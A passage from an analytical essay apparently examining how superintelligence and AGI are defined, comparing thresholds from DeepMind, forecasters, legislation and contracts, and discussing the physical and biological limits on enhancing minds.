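| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.6 | B |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 | B |
| about 0.29 | 3.8 | 3.8 | neither |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.2 | A |
| 0.8 | 40 | 2.4 | A |

Someone who needed 50 ordinary contracts checked by this afternoon would sensibly give speed a high weight, while someone hoping for a new theory of gravity might give it almost none. The right weight depends on the purpose, so there is no single true one to discover. If a definition sets the bar for superintelligence at 4 times the human level, A is a superintelligence and B is not at a weight of 0.5, but the reverse is true at 0.2.

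The figure of five times human quality is also a stipulation, and the overall ranking depends on it. We can measure speed by timing both minds on the same work, but quality has no comparable unit. If we squared the original quality scores, every mind would keep its place in the order of quality, but B would have 25 times human quality instead of five, and the overall ranking of A and B would flip at a weight of about 0.45. With a weight of 0.35, A is ahead on the original scale and B is ahead on the squared one.

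In the 1984 Olympic decathlon, for example, Daley Thompson initially finished one point short of Jürgen Hingsen's world record. The sport then adopted new tables for converting times and distances into points. Under these, Thompson's ten performances were worth 15 points more than those in Hingsen's record, though the performances themselves had not changed. The tables are useful because a decathlon needs a winner, but nobody thinks they show how many centimetres of high jump are really equal to a second of the 1,500 metres.

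A and B may have no overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar problem about colour. If two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, there may be no answer to which is redder. This is an objection to any degree theory that places all statements on a single scale of truth, because "A is superintelligent" might be neither more nor less true than "B is superintelligent", nor equally true.

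Aguilera Briones shows how competing measures can lead to opposite verdicts on AGI. He took the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several types of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a psychological profile of abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. He could not judge it under economic definitions without evidence about how much human labour the systems had replaced. He did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so his verdicts are out of date and need independent checking. But the disagreement does not depend on the date, because the definitions measure different things.

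### Kelly's objection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that this problem makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence is not a single dimension. He suggests trying to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. He argues that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking, because each animal has its own mixture of abilities. He says a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns for years, which no human could match, though its other abilities are much weaker than ours. He thinks machines will likewise be better than people in some ways and worse in others, and that "alien" would describe them more accurately than "superhuman".

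Kelly is right that there is no agreed single scale for all minds. Intelligence tests work fairly well for people because someone who is good at one kind of test is usually above average at others. This pattern may not hold across species or between people and machines. It might also stop holding for enhanced people, since a memory implant could greatly improve one ability without changing the others. Legg and Hutter's measure puts every agent on one scale, but it requires choosing how much weight to give each task, and those weights vary with the programming language used to measure the task's complexity.

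However, some comparisons do not need a single scale. If one mind is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on at least one, it ranks higher under any positive weights. Rescaling the dimensions does not change this, because the comparison uses only the order within each. A and B cannot be ranked against each other this way, but both rank above an ordinary human, because A is faster with equal quality and B is ahead in both speed and quality. A mind far ahead of people on every dimension would be smarter than people, even though there might be no answer to how many times smarter.

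Kelly replies that no such mind will exist. He argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so nothing can be the best at everything, and a general-purpose mind cannot match specialised ones. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can beat a person at any physical feat, but no single machine can beat an average person at all of them.

Kelly's argument sets the bar too high, because a superintelligence only has to be better than people, not the best possible mind on every dimension. Trade-offs force a designer to give up one thing for another when her resources are fixed, but with more resources or a better design she can improve everything together. A modern laptop is faster than a 1985 desktop, holds more data and weighs less, though a designer who cared only about weight could have made it lighter still. The AI systems of 2017 were also much narrower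 than today's. A single language model can now write programs, translate, prove theorems and hold a conversation. It is still not ahead of people on every dimension, given the weaknesses in continual learning and planning that Genewein and colleagues describe, so Kelly's prediction has not failed. But the example of physical machines supports it much less than it once did.

Requiring a superintelligence to beat people on every dimension does not settle how large the margin must be. A mind 1 per cent better than people at everything would pass, yet no one would call it a superintelligence. The result also depends on the list of dimensions, because a longer and more detailed list makes it more likely that people will be ahead somewhere, perhaps at remembering a smell from childhood. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for such exceptions, but somebody must then decide which ones are too important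 to ignore, which is a way of weighting the dimensions.

How we weight different abilities matters less as a mind's lead over people grows. A mind that is enormously ahead in nearly everything and slightly behind in remembering smells ranks above people unless we give memory for smells an absurdly high weight. Similarly, hardly anyone doubts that humans are more intelligent than squirrels, even if squirrels are better at finding acorns.

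### Clear cases on either side

Some cases are clear even though others are borderline. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* notes that there was no exact day when computers began to play human-level chess, but they had already reached that level by the time they could crush the world champion. Similarly, a student who has taken modafinil is not a superintelligence, but a mind that outperformed every human institution at science, strategy, business and persuasion would be one, on any reasonable choice of weights, tools and deadlines. A series of small steps connects these two cases, but that does not show that there is no real difference between them, since small steps also connect a newborn baby and a pensioner.

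Vagueness does imply that some disputes have no answer. An enhanced woman might be a doubtful case only because nobody has tested her on enough tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a *relative* borderline case, and more tests would settle it. In an *absolute* borderline case, people could know all her scores and still disagree, because the word "superintelligent" does not determine how to count them, so more evidence would not help. Aguilera Briones suspects that arguments over AGI will persist for a related reason, because "intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description, and rival groups disagree about what deserves the praise. He is probably right about cases near the boundary, but cases far above it would presumably meet most of the rival definitions he discusses.

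A mind could cross even a vague boundary quickly. If the operator took one step a second, the emulation would go from human speed to a thousand times human speed in under twelve minutes. She might skip the intermediate steps and turn the dial straight to 1,000, so that no borderline case existed. The word "superintelligence" would be just as vague, but nobody would have trouble applying it. If at some point a small addition to a brain let its owner understand things she never could before, that would be a natural place to draw a line, although Bostrom's definition doesn't mention it.

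People can always draw a line when they need one. The law in many countries sets adulthood at 18, though nobody thinks a person's mind changes overnight on that birthday. The line is useful because it is simple, anyone can check it, and it rarely contradicts judgments people were already sure of. A threshold of three years would be just as precise, but it would wrongly count young children as adults.

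## Thresholds set by laboratories, forecasters and lawmakers

Forecasters, companies and lawmakers need a threshold for advanced AI. Someone who bets on when superintelligence will arrive has to know what would settle the bet, and a government can't ban something it hasn't defined. Their thresholds are more specific than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", but they are set at very different levels. Almost all of them apply only to machines, so they would exclude an enhanced human who met Bostrom's definition.

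### Levels of AGI

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by how well they do tasks compared with people (performance) and by how wide a range of tasks they can do that well (generality).

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not graded | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
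| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none; this would be ASI |

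The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is graded at a given level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

Level 5 is a big step up from level 4. If a million people practise a profession, a level 4 system at the 99th percentile is worse than about 10,000 of them, whereas a level 5 system beats them all. A system slightly better than the best human at every task would be an ASI on this scale, but it would not meet Bostrom's requirement that a superintelligence greatly exceed human performance.

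Morris and colleagues also leave open what share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100 per cent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the scale treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five levels of generality instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). DeepMind has since begun working on which tasks to use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities an AGI should match.

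Another open choice is whether the humans may use AI tools during the comparison. Morris and colleagues think this depends on the task. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, it would be more useful to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one without them, because the car would replace drivers who have those aids.

The levels grade what a system can do, whether or not anyone has released it. This makes sense for a safety measure, since a company could have an ASI in its data centre before the public hears of it. But a system's performance in tests can differ from what people get from it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the instructions needed to get its best results.

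### Ten years of work by a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as level 2 but set the bar for ASI above level 5. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They compare such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The group can draw on the whole human population and organise itself in whatever way works best, even by leaving the problem to one brilliant person.

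To see how high this threshold is, suppose the group has 30,000 members who each work 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 600 million hours over ten years. The emulated woman from the sorites example, running at 1,000 times human speed without sleeping, would get about 88 million hours of thinking in that time. Even if she were an expert in everything, she would fall far behind on any work that the group could divide up. She would do much better on a problem that nobody could divide, such as a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. She could do ten working years of such reasoning in 20 hours, and the group could not speed up its own work by adding experts. But she still would not qualify as an ASI, which has to outperform the group on virtually all tasks.

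Genewein and colleagues rejected a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system qualifies only if adding people to it no longer helps. Suppose that on some performance measure the 2010 group scores 300, the system scores 900, and the two together score 950. The system easily meets the ten-year threshold, but people are not obsolete because adding them still raises the score by 50.

### A margin of two standard errors

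Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tried to replace adverbs such as "greatly" with a statistical test. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. Chojecki's scale runs from fixed automation at level 0 through AGI at level 4 to superintelligence at level 5. To reach level 5, a system must beat an ensemble of human experts in each family of tasks by a margin of

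m = (average score of the system − average score of the experts) / (s/√n)

where n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the lead from one task to another. A suggested threshold is m = 2, which corresponds to roughly 95 per cent confidence that the lead is not due to chance.

Because m measures how certain the lead is, not how large it is, enough testing would make almost any real lead count as superhuman. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the system leads by 0.01 on average, and s is 0.1. With 25 tasks, m is 0.5 and the system fails. With 400 tasks, m is 2 and it passes, although it is no better than before.

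Chojecki has other requirements that partly make up for this. To reach level 5, a system must raise a combined index of its abilities two fixed steps above its value at level 4. In one version, each step divides the shortfall from a perfect score by about 2.7, so a system that reached level 4 with an index of 0.90 would need about 0.986. The system must also keep improving itself and finding new tools. A system that could outthink every human institution but couldn't change itself would not qualify, which seems wrong for a definition of superintelligence, though it might be reasonable for a measure of autonomy.

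Nobody has yet used the scale to certify whether a real system is superintelligent, and Chojecki's demonstrations use synthetic data. The labels are also unsettled, as *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a slightly later paper on the same scale, describes level 4 as both AGI and a behavioural analogue of "superintelligent" performance.

### What forecasters ask about

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, specifies how large the margin over humans must be. In its December 2025 forecasting model, an AI system is an artificial superintelligence (ASI) if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. Suppose the best chess player has a rating of 2,850 and the median professional has 2,500. An ASI would then need a rating of 2,850 + 2 × 350 = 3,550, and would score about 98 points in 100 games against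 the best player. Writing novels and running a hospital have no such ratings, so it is much less clear what twice the lead would be in those tasks.

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has a question about how long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence. The question defines a superintelligent AI as one that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. Matching the best humans is enough, but "any task" requires more breadth than "virtually all". Like the 2010 limit in DeepMind's threshold, the 2021 date prevents future human enhancement from raising the standard.

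Metaculus also has two questions about earlier milestones, with longer lists of tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a text-based Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), a test of common-sense reasoning and a school mathematics exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. For the "first general AI system", it must pass a tougher two-hour Turing test, do well on exam questions in many subjects and on programming problems, and control a robot to assemble a model car from written instructions. These lists make the questions easier to settle, but a system could pass every test and still be poor at skills they leave out, such as long-term planning.

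### A petition, two laws, a bill and a contract

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It describes the goal of the leading AI companies as superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement does not mention enhanced people, but "all humans" would presumably include them. If implants made a few people far more capable than everyone else, a machine could outperform the rest of humanity and still not meet that description.

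The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a much lower threshold. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three properties: it can operate on its own for long periods in pursuit of broad goals, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and it has the potential to change itself in ways that might escape human control. The performance requirement is close to what most people mean by AGI. The other two make the definition mainly about danger, which is sensible for a bill about risk, but they exclude a brilliant system that could only answer questions.

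Laws already in force set thresholds by training computation rather than by comparing machines with people. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from September 2025, applies to models whose developers used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train them, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵. A regulator can check these figures far more easily than whether a system outperforms everyone. But if the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after about two years a developer could match a model just above either threshold with a tenth of the computation, well below the threshold.

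Contracts can also set a threshold. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to OpenAI's technology generating $100 billion in profit. Microsoft's rights to that technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so both companies had a financial interest in when anyone declared it. Fletcher and Khan note that such a threshold might reward delay or ambiguity about what a system can do. Profit is also a poor measure of ability because it depends on prices and competition. A company might reach $100 billion by selling a system much less capable than a superintelligence to enough people, but would never reach it by giving a superintelligence away.

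### Measuring how fast a system learns

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers should stop using human level as their benchmark. They think human intelligence isn't really general, and that people fail to notice this because they compare themselves only with one another. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but programs that are not hard to write play far better, so he is good only by human standards.

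In place of AGI they propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This avoids an ever-growing list of tests and allows a system to specialise, which they consider unavoidable. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem, and conclude that different AIs should handle tasks as different as protein folding and folding laundry.

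In December 2025, shortly before the paper appeared, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that people who claim humans aren't general are confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis considers a brain general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

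Hassabis describes what a human mind could attain if its limits were much looser, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe what it can attain within the limits it has. These are partly different questions, so both sides could be right. Whether a person is "general" then depends on which limits one holds fixed, much as with Deutsch's universal explainers.

The No Free Lunch theorem supports the case for SAI less than it seems to. It weights every possible problem equally, and almost all possible problems have no learnable pattern. Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simple environments, and under that weighting some learners are better than others overall. Specialists can still be worth building because they are cheaper or better at one job, but that is an engineering question the theorem doesn't settle.

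Speed of learning is also hard to measure. Suppose one system learns a game to a professional standard in an hour by playing a million practice games, while another takes a day but needs only 100 games. Which is better depends on whether the task allows unlimited practice, as a game does, or very little, as surgery does. Anyone measuring speed would also have to decide how to score a system that learns instantly because its training already included something similar. Goldfeder and colleagues have changed what a system must show, from skill to the ability to acquire it, but their threshold still depends on human performance, because SAI has to exceed humans at whatever they can do.

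### Three cases

The table applies these thresholds to a leading AI model of 2026, an average person emulated at 1,000 times normal speed, and a large firm whose staff use AI. It includes California's threshold for comparison, although that threshold is not meant to identify superintelligence.

| Line | Enhanced humans | Leading 2026 model | Sped-up emulation | Firm using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
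| Level 5 of the levels of AGI | not covered | no | not at first | no; closest to level 0 |
| DeepMind's ten-year bar | not covered | no | no | no; not artificial |
| Human help adds nothing | not covered | no | no | no |
| Kardashev-style level 5 | not covered | no | no | no; it resembles the expert ensemble |
| AI Futures Project's ASI | not covered | no | not at first | no; not an AI |
| Metaculus's superintelligent AI | not covered | no | not at first | no; not an AI |
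| 2025 Statement | not covered | no | doubtful | no |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | not covered | arguable | arguable | no |
| California's 10²⁶ operations | not covered | almost certainly | probably not | only the models it trains |
| SAI | wording allows them | not shown | perhaps | only if a firm is one intelligence |

The AI model fails most of the tests because it is weak at continual learning and long-term planning. It comes closest to meeting the Senate bill's threshold, which requires only human-level performance in most domains, but people could disagree about whether it has reached that level.

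The emulation is harder to judge. On her first day she has average skills but can use them very quickly. After a year she has had the equivalent of 1,000 years to study, and nobody knows how good an average person could become in that time. California's threshold probably wouldn't cover her however good she became, because nobody trained her. The Senate bill might cover her even at ordinary human speed, if a court accepted that she was an AI. This is because she would match human performance, pursue broad goals for years, and perhaps be able to alter her own software. But it would be odd to call her a superintelligence at that speed, because she would be no cleverer than the average person.

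A large firm can do far more than any individual, and with the AI of 2026 it might beat a group with 2010 technology at some kinds of work, such as programming. It fails to meet the definitions mainly because it is made of people. Morris and colleagues put systems that rely on human workers at level 0, however well they perform. None of the definitions specifies how many staff the firm would have to replace with AI to count as an AI system.

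### How definitions move predicted dates

Definitions of AGI differ enough to change a forecast a great deal. Morris and colleagues place one definition, which the language models of 2023 already met, at level 1 of their scale. They place OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, at level 4. Someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who expects it in 2035 might therefore agree about what AI can do and when.

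*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, reviewed the main forecasts. Language models drafted most of the text and the human authors checked it. The table combines the survey results cited in the report with two newer sources: the Metaculus question list of July 2026 and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026).

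| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2026 | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | "first general AI system", including the robot | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
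| AI researchers, 2023 | full automation of labour | 2116 |

The two Metaculus dates probably differ mostly because of their definitions, since the same site asked both questions at the same time and about as many forecasters answered each. The forecasters expect the harder test to take about four years longer to pass.

The 69-year gap between the two survey dates looks like an even larger effect of definition. The survey defined full automation as the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and it told researchers to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues, however, say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from people answering differently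 when a question mentions jobs, rather than from a real difference between the two milestones.

Forecast dates also change when the definition stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that framing a question about the same milestone differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, asking researchers for the year by which they think an event is 50 per cent likely gives different forecasts from asking for the probability that it will happen by a given year.

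The Forecasting Research Institute's date is 18 years later than Metaculus's date for the first general AI system. Its definition doesn't require a robot, but it is stricter in that it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Different people also made the two forecasts, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from disagreement about the future of AI without asking both groups both questions. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, because people with similar training in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on what they are predicting.

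## Whether human cognitive limits can be lifted in principle

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive assume that it can exist. If superintelligence is human thinking without its limits, it can exist only if something can think without those limits. A machine might be able to even if no living brain could. A living brain might also be able to, but the person might not survive the change. These possibilities need separate arguments because a brain may be unable to do what a computer can, and facts about brains do not settle whether someone with a very different brain would still be the same person.

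### The argument from contingency

Many human limits look like accidents of biology. Neurons are slow because they signal by moving charged atoms through membranes. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on what a person can eat. This suggests a simple argument:

1. Human cognitive limits result from particular features of human biology.
2. Physics allows systems without those features.
3. Some of those systems could think at least as well as people do.
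4. Therefore, there could be a mind without the limits.

Existing computers already support the second premise, since they signal faster than neurons, can be as large as a warehouse, and store information that can be copied. The third premise is more controversial. Chalmers defends it by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that a simulation detailed enough to reproduce its internal processes would behave as it does. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build an artificial system that used the same processes. This reply would fail if something non-physical controlled the brain, but Chalmers sees little evidence of that. He does have some sympathy with the view that consciousness itself is not physical. AI systems that produce original mathematics are more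 direct evidence that at least some difficult thinking does not require neurons.

The argument covers each limit separately, but physics might not allow a mind to escape all of them at once. For instance, a larger mind has longer internal delays. The argument also doesn't show how far above people a mind could be. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound on intelligence. Sotala supports this in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* by noting that the width of the birth canal and the unreliability of the channels that let charged atoms into neurons both restrict the human brain, but neither is related to the point at which extra intelligence stops being useful. It would be a coincidence if these restrictions had stopped human intelligence at exactly that point.

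Sotala also looks for signs that the benefits of intelligence level off near the top of the human range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented Americans identified between 1972 and 1997. Within the top 1 per cent of ability, about 32 per cent of those in the highest quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20 per cent of those in the lowest, and 3 per cent gained tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4 per cent. These results show no sign of a plateau, though some of the difference may come from schooling or ambition, and results from within the human range are weak evidence about what lies beyond it.

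### How much computation 20 watts allows

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for one part of computing, which gives a rough idea of how much room there is above the brain. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. Erasing a bit means resetting it to a fixed value, such as 0, whatever it was before. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's 20 watts would therefore pay for at most

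20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second

In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does. The brain therefore seems to be 7 million times less efficient than physics allows (7 × 10²¹ divided by 10¹⁵, the middle of that range).

That comparison is misleading because one operation can erase many bits. A computer that adds two 32-bit numbers and keeps only the sum starts with 64 bits and ends with at most 33, so it erases at least 31. Ordinary circuits also discard many intermediate results, and multiplying two numbers can easily erase a thousand bits or more. The table assumes 1,000 erasures per operation.

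| Operations per second needed to match the brain | Erasures per second | Room for improvement at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ | 700,000 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ | 7,000 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁰ | 70 times |

The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, and in principle it could be zero. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation reversibly, without erasing anything along the way, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy use per *operation*. Engineers have built only experimental reversible computers.

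Measurements of real neurons also suggest that they use far more energy than the Landauer minimum. In 1998 the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that a synapse in a blowfly's eye uses about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, to transmit one bit. Each molecule supplies roughly 20 kT of energy, so transmitting a bit takes about 300,000 times that minimum. The comparison is inexact because the minimum applies to erasing a bit rather than transmitting one, but a gap this large makes it unlikely that neurons are close to the minimum.

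### Cannell's argument that the brain is nearly optimal

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that most of this apparent room does not exist. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain was about a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell replied that the Landauer minimum, kT ln 2, is the wrong standard, because a device can approach it only by working very slowly. A useful switch must also resist errors caused by heat. Keeping these below about one in 10¹⁵ requires an energy barrier of roughly kT × ln(10¹⁵), which is 50 times the Landauer minimum.

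Cannell also points out that the brain spends much of its energy moving signals. He estimated the minimum energy needed to move a bit one nanometre along a wire, and concluded that the brain already performs close to the limit for a conventional computer of its size and power.

Critics objected mainly to the estimate for wires. *The Brain Is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) argues that the energy used per nanometre reflects how engineers usually build small wires, not a law of physics. Light in a good optical fibre, for example, travels about 15 kilometres before it loses half its power. A switch also need not waste all the energy in its barrier each time it operates. These objections seem right about what is possible in principle, but Cannell's figures may still be a reasonable guide to what engineers can do with small electrical wires.

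Even if the brain did as much thinking per joule as physically possible, a mind with more power could do more thinking. A one-megawatt computer would use as much power as 50,000 brains. Efficiency matters much more for an enhanced human, whose brain has to run on food and shed its heat through the head.

Physics leaves room for improvement, but engineers may find it hard to use. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, though he does not claim that this is physically impossible. His main reason is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies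 spent far more on research.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) responds to a similar argument from the AI researcher Toby Walsh by noting that shrinking gains can still add up to an unlimited total, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This is correct, but the series needs about 10⁴³ terms to get past 100, so something possible in principle can still be out of reach in practice.

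### What a larger or faster brain would cost

A biological brain is harder to improve than a computer because its parts depend on one another. Sotala lists some of the constraints, following a 2011 article by the science writer Douglas Fox. They include the brain's demand for energy, the speed of its signals, the space its wiring takes up and the size of a baby's head.

Wiring becomes a problem in larger brains because connections can multiply faster than neurons. If a brain had twice as many neurons, and each still connected to the same proportion of the others, it would have four times as many connections. The extra fibres would take up space, pushing the neurons further apart and making the fibres longer. Large brains avoid some of this by connecting each neuron to a smaller proportion of the others, but a signal may then have to pass through more neurons to reach its target.

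Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but they need much more room. In a fibre without an insulating sheath, speed increases roughly with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes a fibre four times as wide, with 16 times the volume. In an insulated fibre, speed increases in proportion to diameter, so doubling it takes four times the volume. Thinner fibres save space, but in a very thin fibre the random opening of a few ion channels can set off a false signal.

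Energy is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. A brain that used 40 watts instead of 20 would need about 410 extra kilocalories a day, roughly the amount in a large sandwich. In a bad year, our ancestors might have starved without those extra calories, but most people in rich countries could easily eat them. The extra heat might be a bigger problem.

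Large heads also make birth dangerous. A woman's pelvis limits the size of the baby's head, and a much wider pelvis might make walking less efficient. Some researchers think the more important limit is how much energy a mother can supply during pregnancy. In either case the brain could still grow after birth, as it already does, though a longer childhood has disadvantages.

Chalmers suspects that for reasons like these, enhancement that keeps a biological core would be only the first stage in a rise to much greater intelligence. The speed of living cells, and perhaps the brain's basic design, would hold the person back. That seems right about speed but is less clear for quality of thought, because some people think much better than others with brains of about the same size and speed, and nobody knows how much better the best possible human brain would be. Sotala notes, for instance, that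 the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's.

### Why evolution has not made people smarter

The psychologists Hills and Hertwig, in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already*, raise a more general objection to enhancement. Natural selection acts on attention and memory, and small changes to the brain's chemistry can improve them, so Hills and Hertwig ask why people have not already evolved better memory if it is simply an advantage. They answer that the mind balances competing demands, so improving one ability is likely to make something else worse. The Association for Psychological Science's press release about the article, *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, compares this to height. Being eight feet tall might be nice, but most hearts could not pump blood that high.

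Some of the evidence comes from drugs, whose effects often follow an inverted U. Suppose performance depends on the level x of some chemical in the brain, and equals 100 − (x − 10)². A drug that raises x by 4 brings someone at 6 to the optimal level and raises her score from 84 to 100. The same dose lowers the score of someone already at 10 from 100 to 84. This may partly explain why stimulants do so little for healthy people on average.

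Other evidence comes from side effects. Hills and Hertwig cite, for example, a change that increases the activity of NMDA receptors, molecules involved in learning, in the hippocampus. In 1999 scientists made mice with such a change. The mice learned and remembered better than normal ones, but a 2001 experiment found that they were also more sensitive to lasting pain. That would be a serious disadvantage to a wild mouse, and probably to a person.

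This is a good reason to be suspicious of any simple drug or genetic change that promises a large benefit for nothing. But evolution favours traits that help animals leave descendants, and people may want something else. It also works by small steps on the materials it has. Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned these points into a test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). For any proposed enhancement, they ask why people have not already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer:

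- Circumstances have changed. A trait that was too expensive for our ancestors may be affordable now.
- People want something that evolution does not favour. Someone might happily accept lower fertility in return for a better memory.
- Evolution could not produce the improvement, or has not had time to. It cannot put a radio transmitter in a head, for example, because no series of small, useful changes leads there.

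If none of these answers fits, the enhancement probably has a hidden cost. The table applies the test to some examples.

| Enhancement | Why people may not have evolved it | Whether it escapes the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A brain that uses twice the energy | food was scarce | largely, where food is plentiful |
| A larger head at birth | birth was too dangerous | partly, with surgery |
| More of a chemical the brain already makes | no obvious reason | probably not |
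| Faster nerve fibres | they take up too much room | no, if the skull stays the same size |
| A memory implant | evolution cannot build one | probably, if it works safely |

Passing the test does not prove that an enhancement is safe, since an implant that evolution could never have built may still damage the brain. It is easy, too, to invent a story about our ancestors that gives the answer one wants. But the test explains how Hills and Hertwig could be right about most simple interventions but wrong that human intelligence cannot be improved. It also suggests that the largest improvements will come from parts unlike anything in a living brain, which raises the question of how much of the original person would remain.

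### Moving a mind onto a computer

A whole-brain emulation would be the most complete replacement. Chalmers describes three ways to make one, none of which is currently possible with a human brain. In destructive uploading, scientists freeze a brain, slice it into thin layers, record its structure and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate neurons and replace them one by one. In non-destructive uploading, a scanner records everything from outside and leaves the brain intact.

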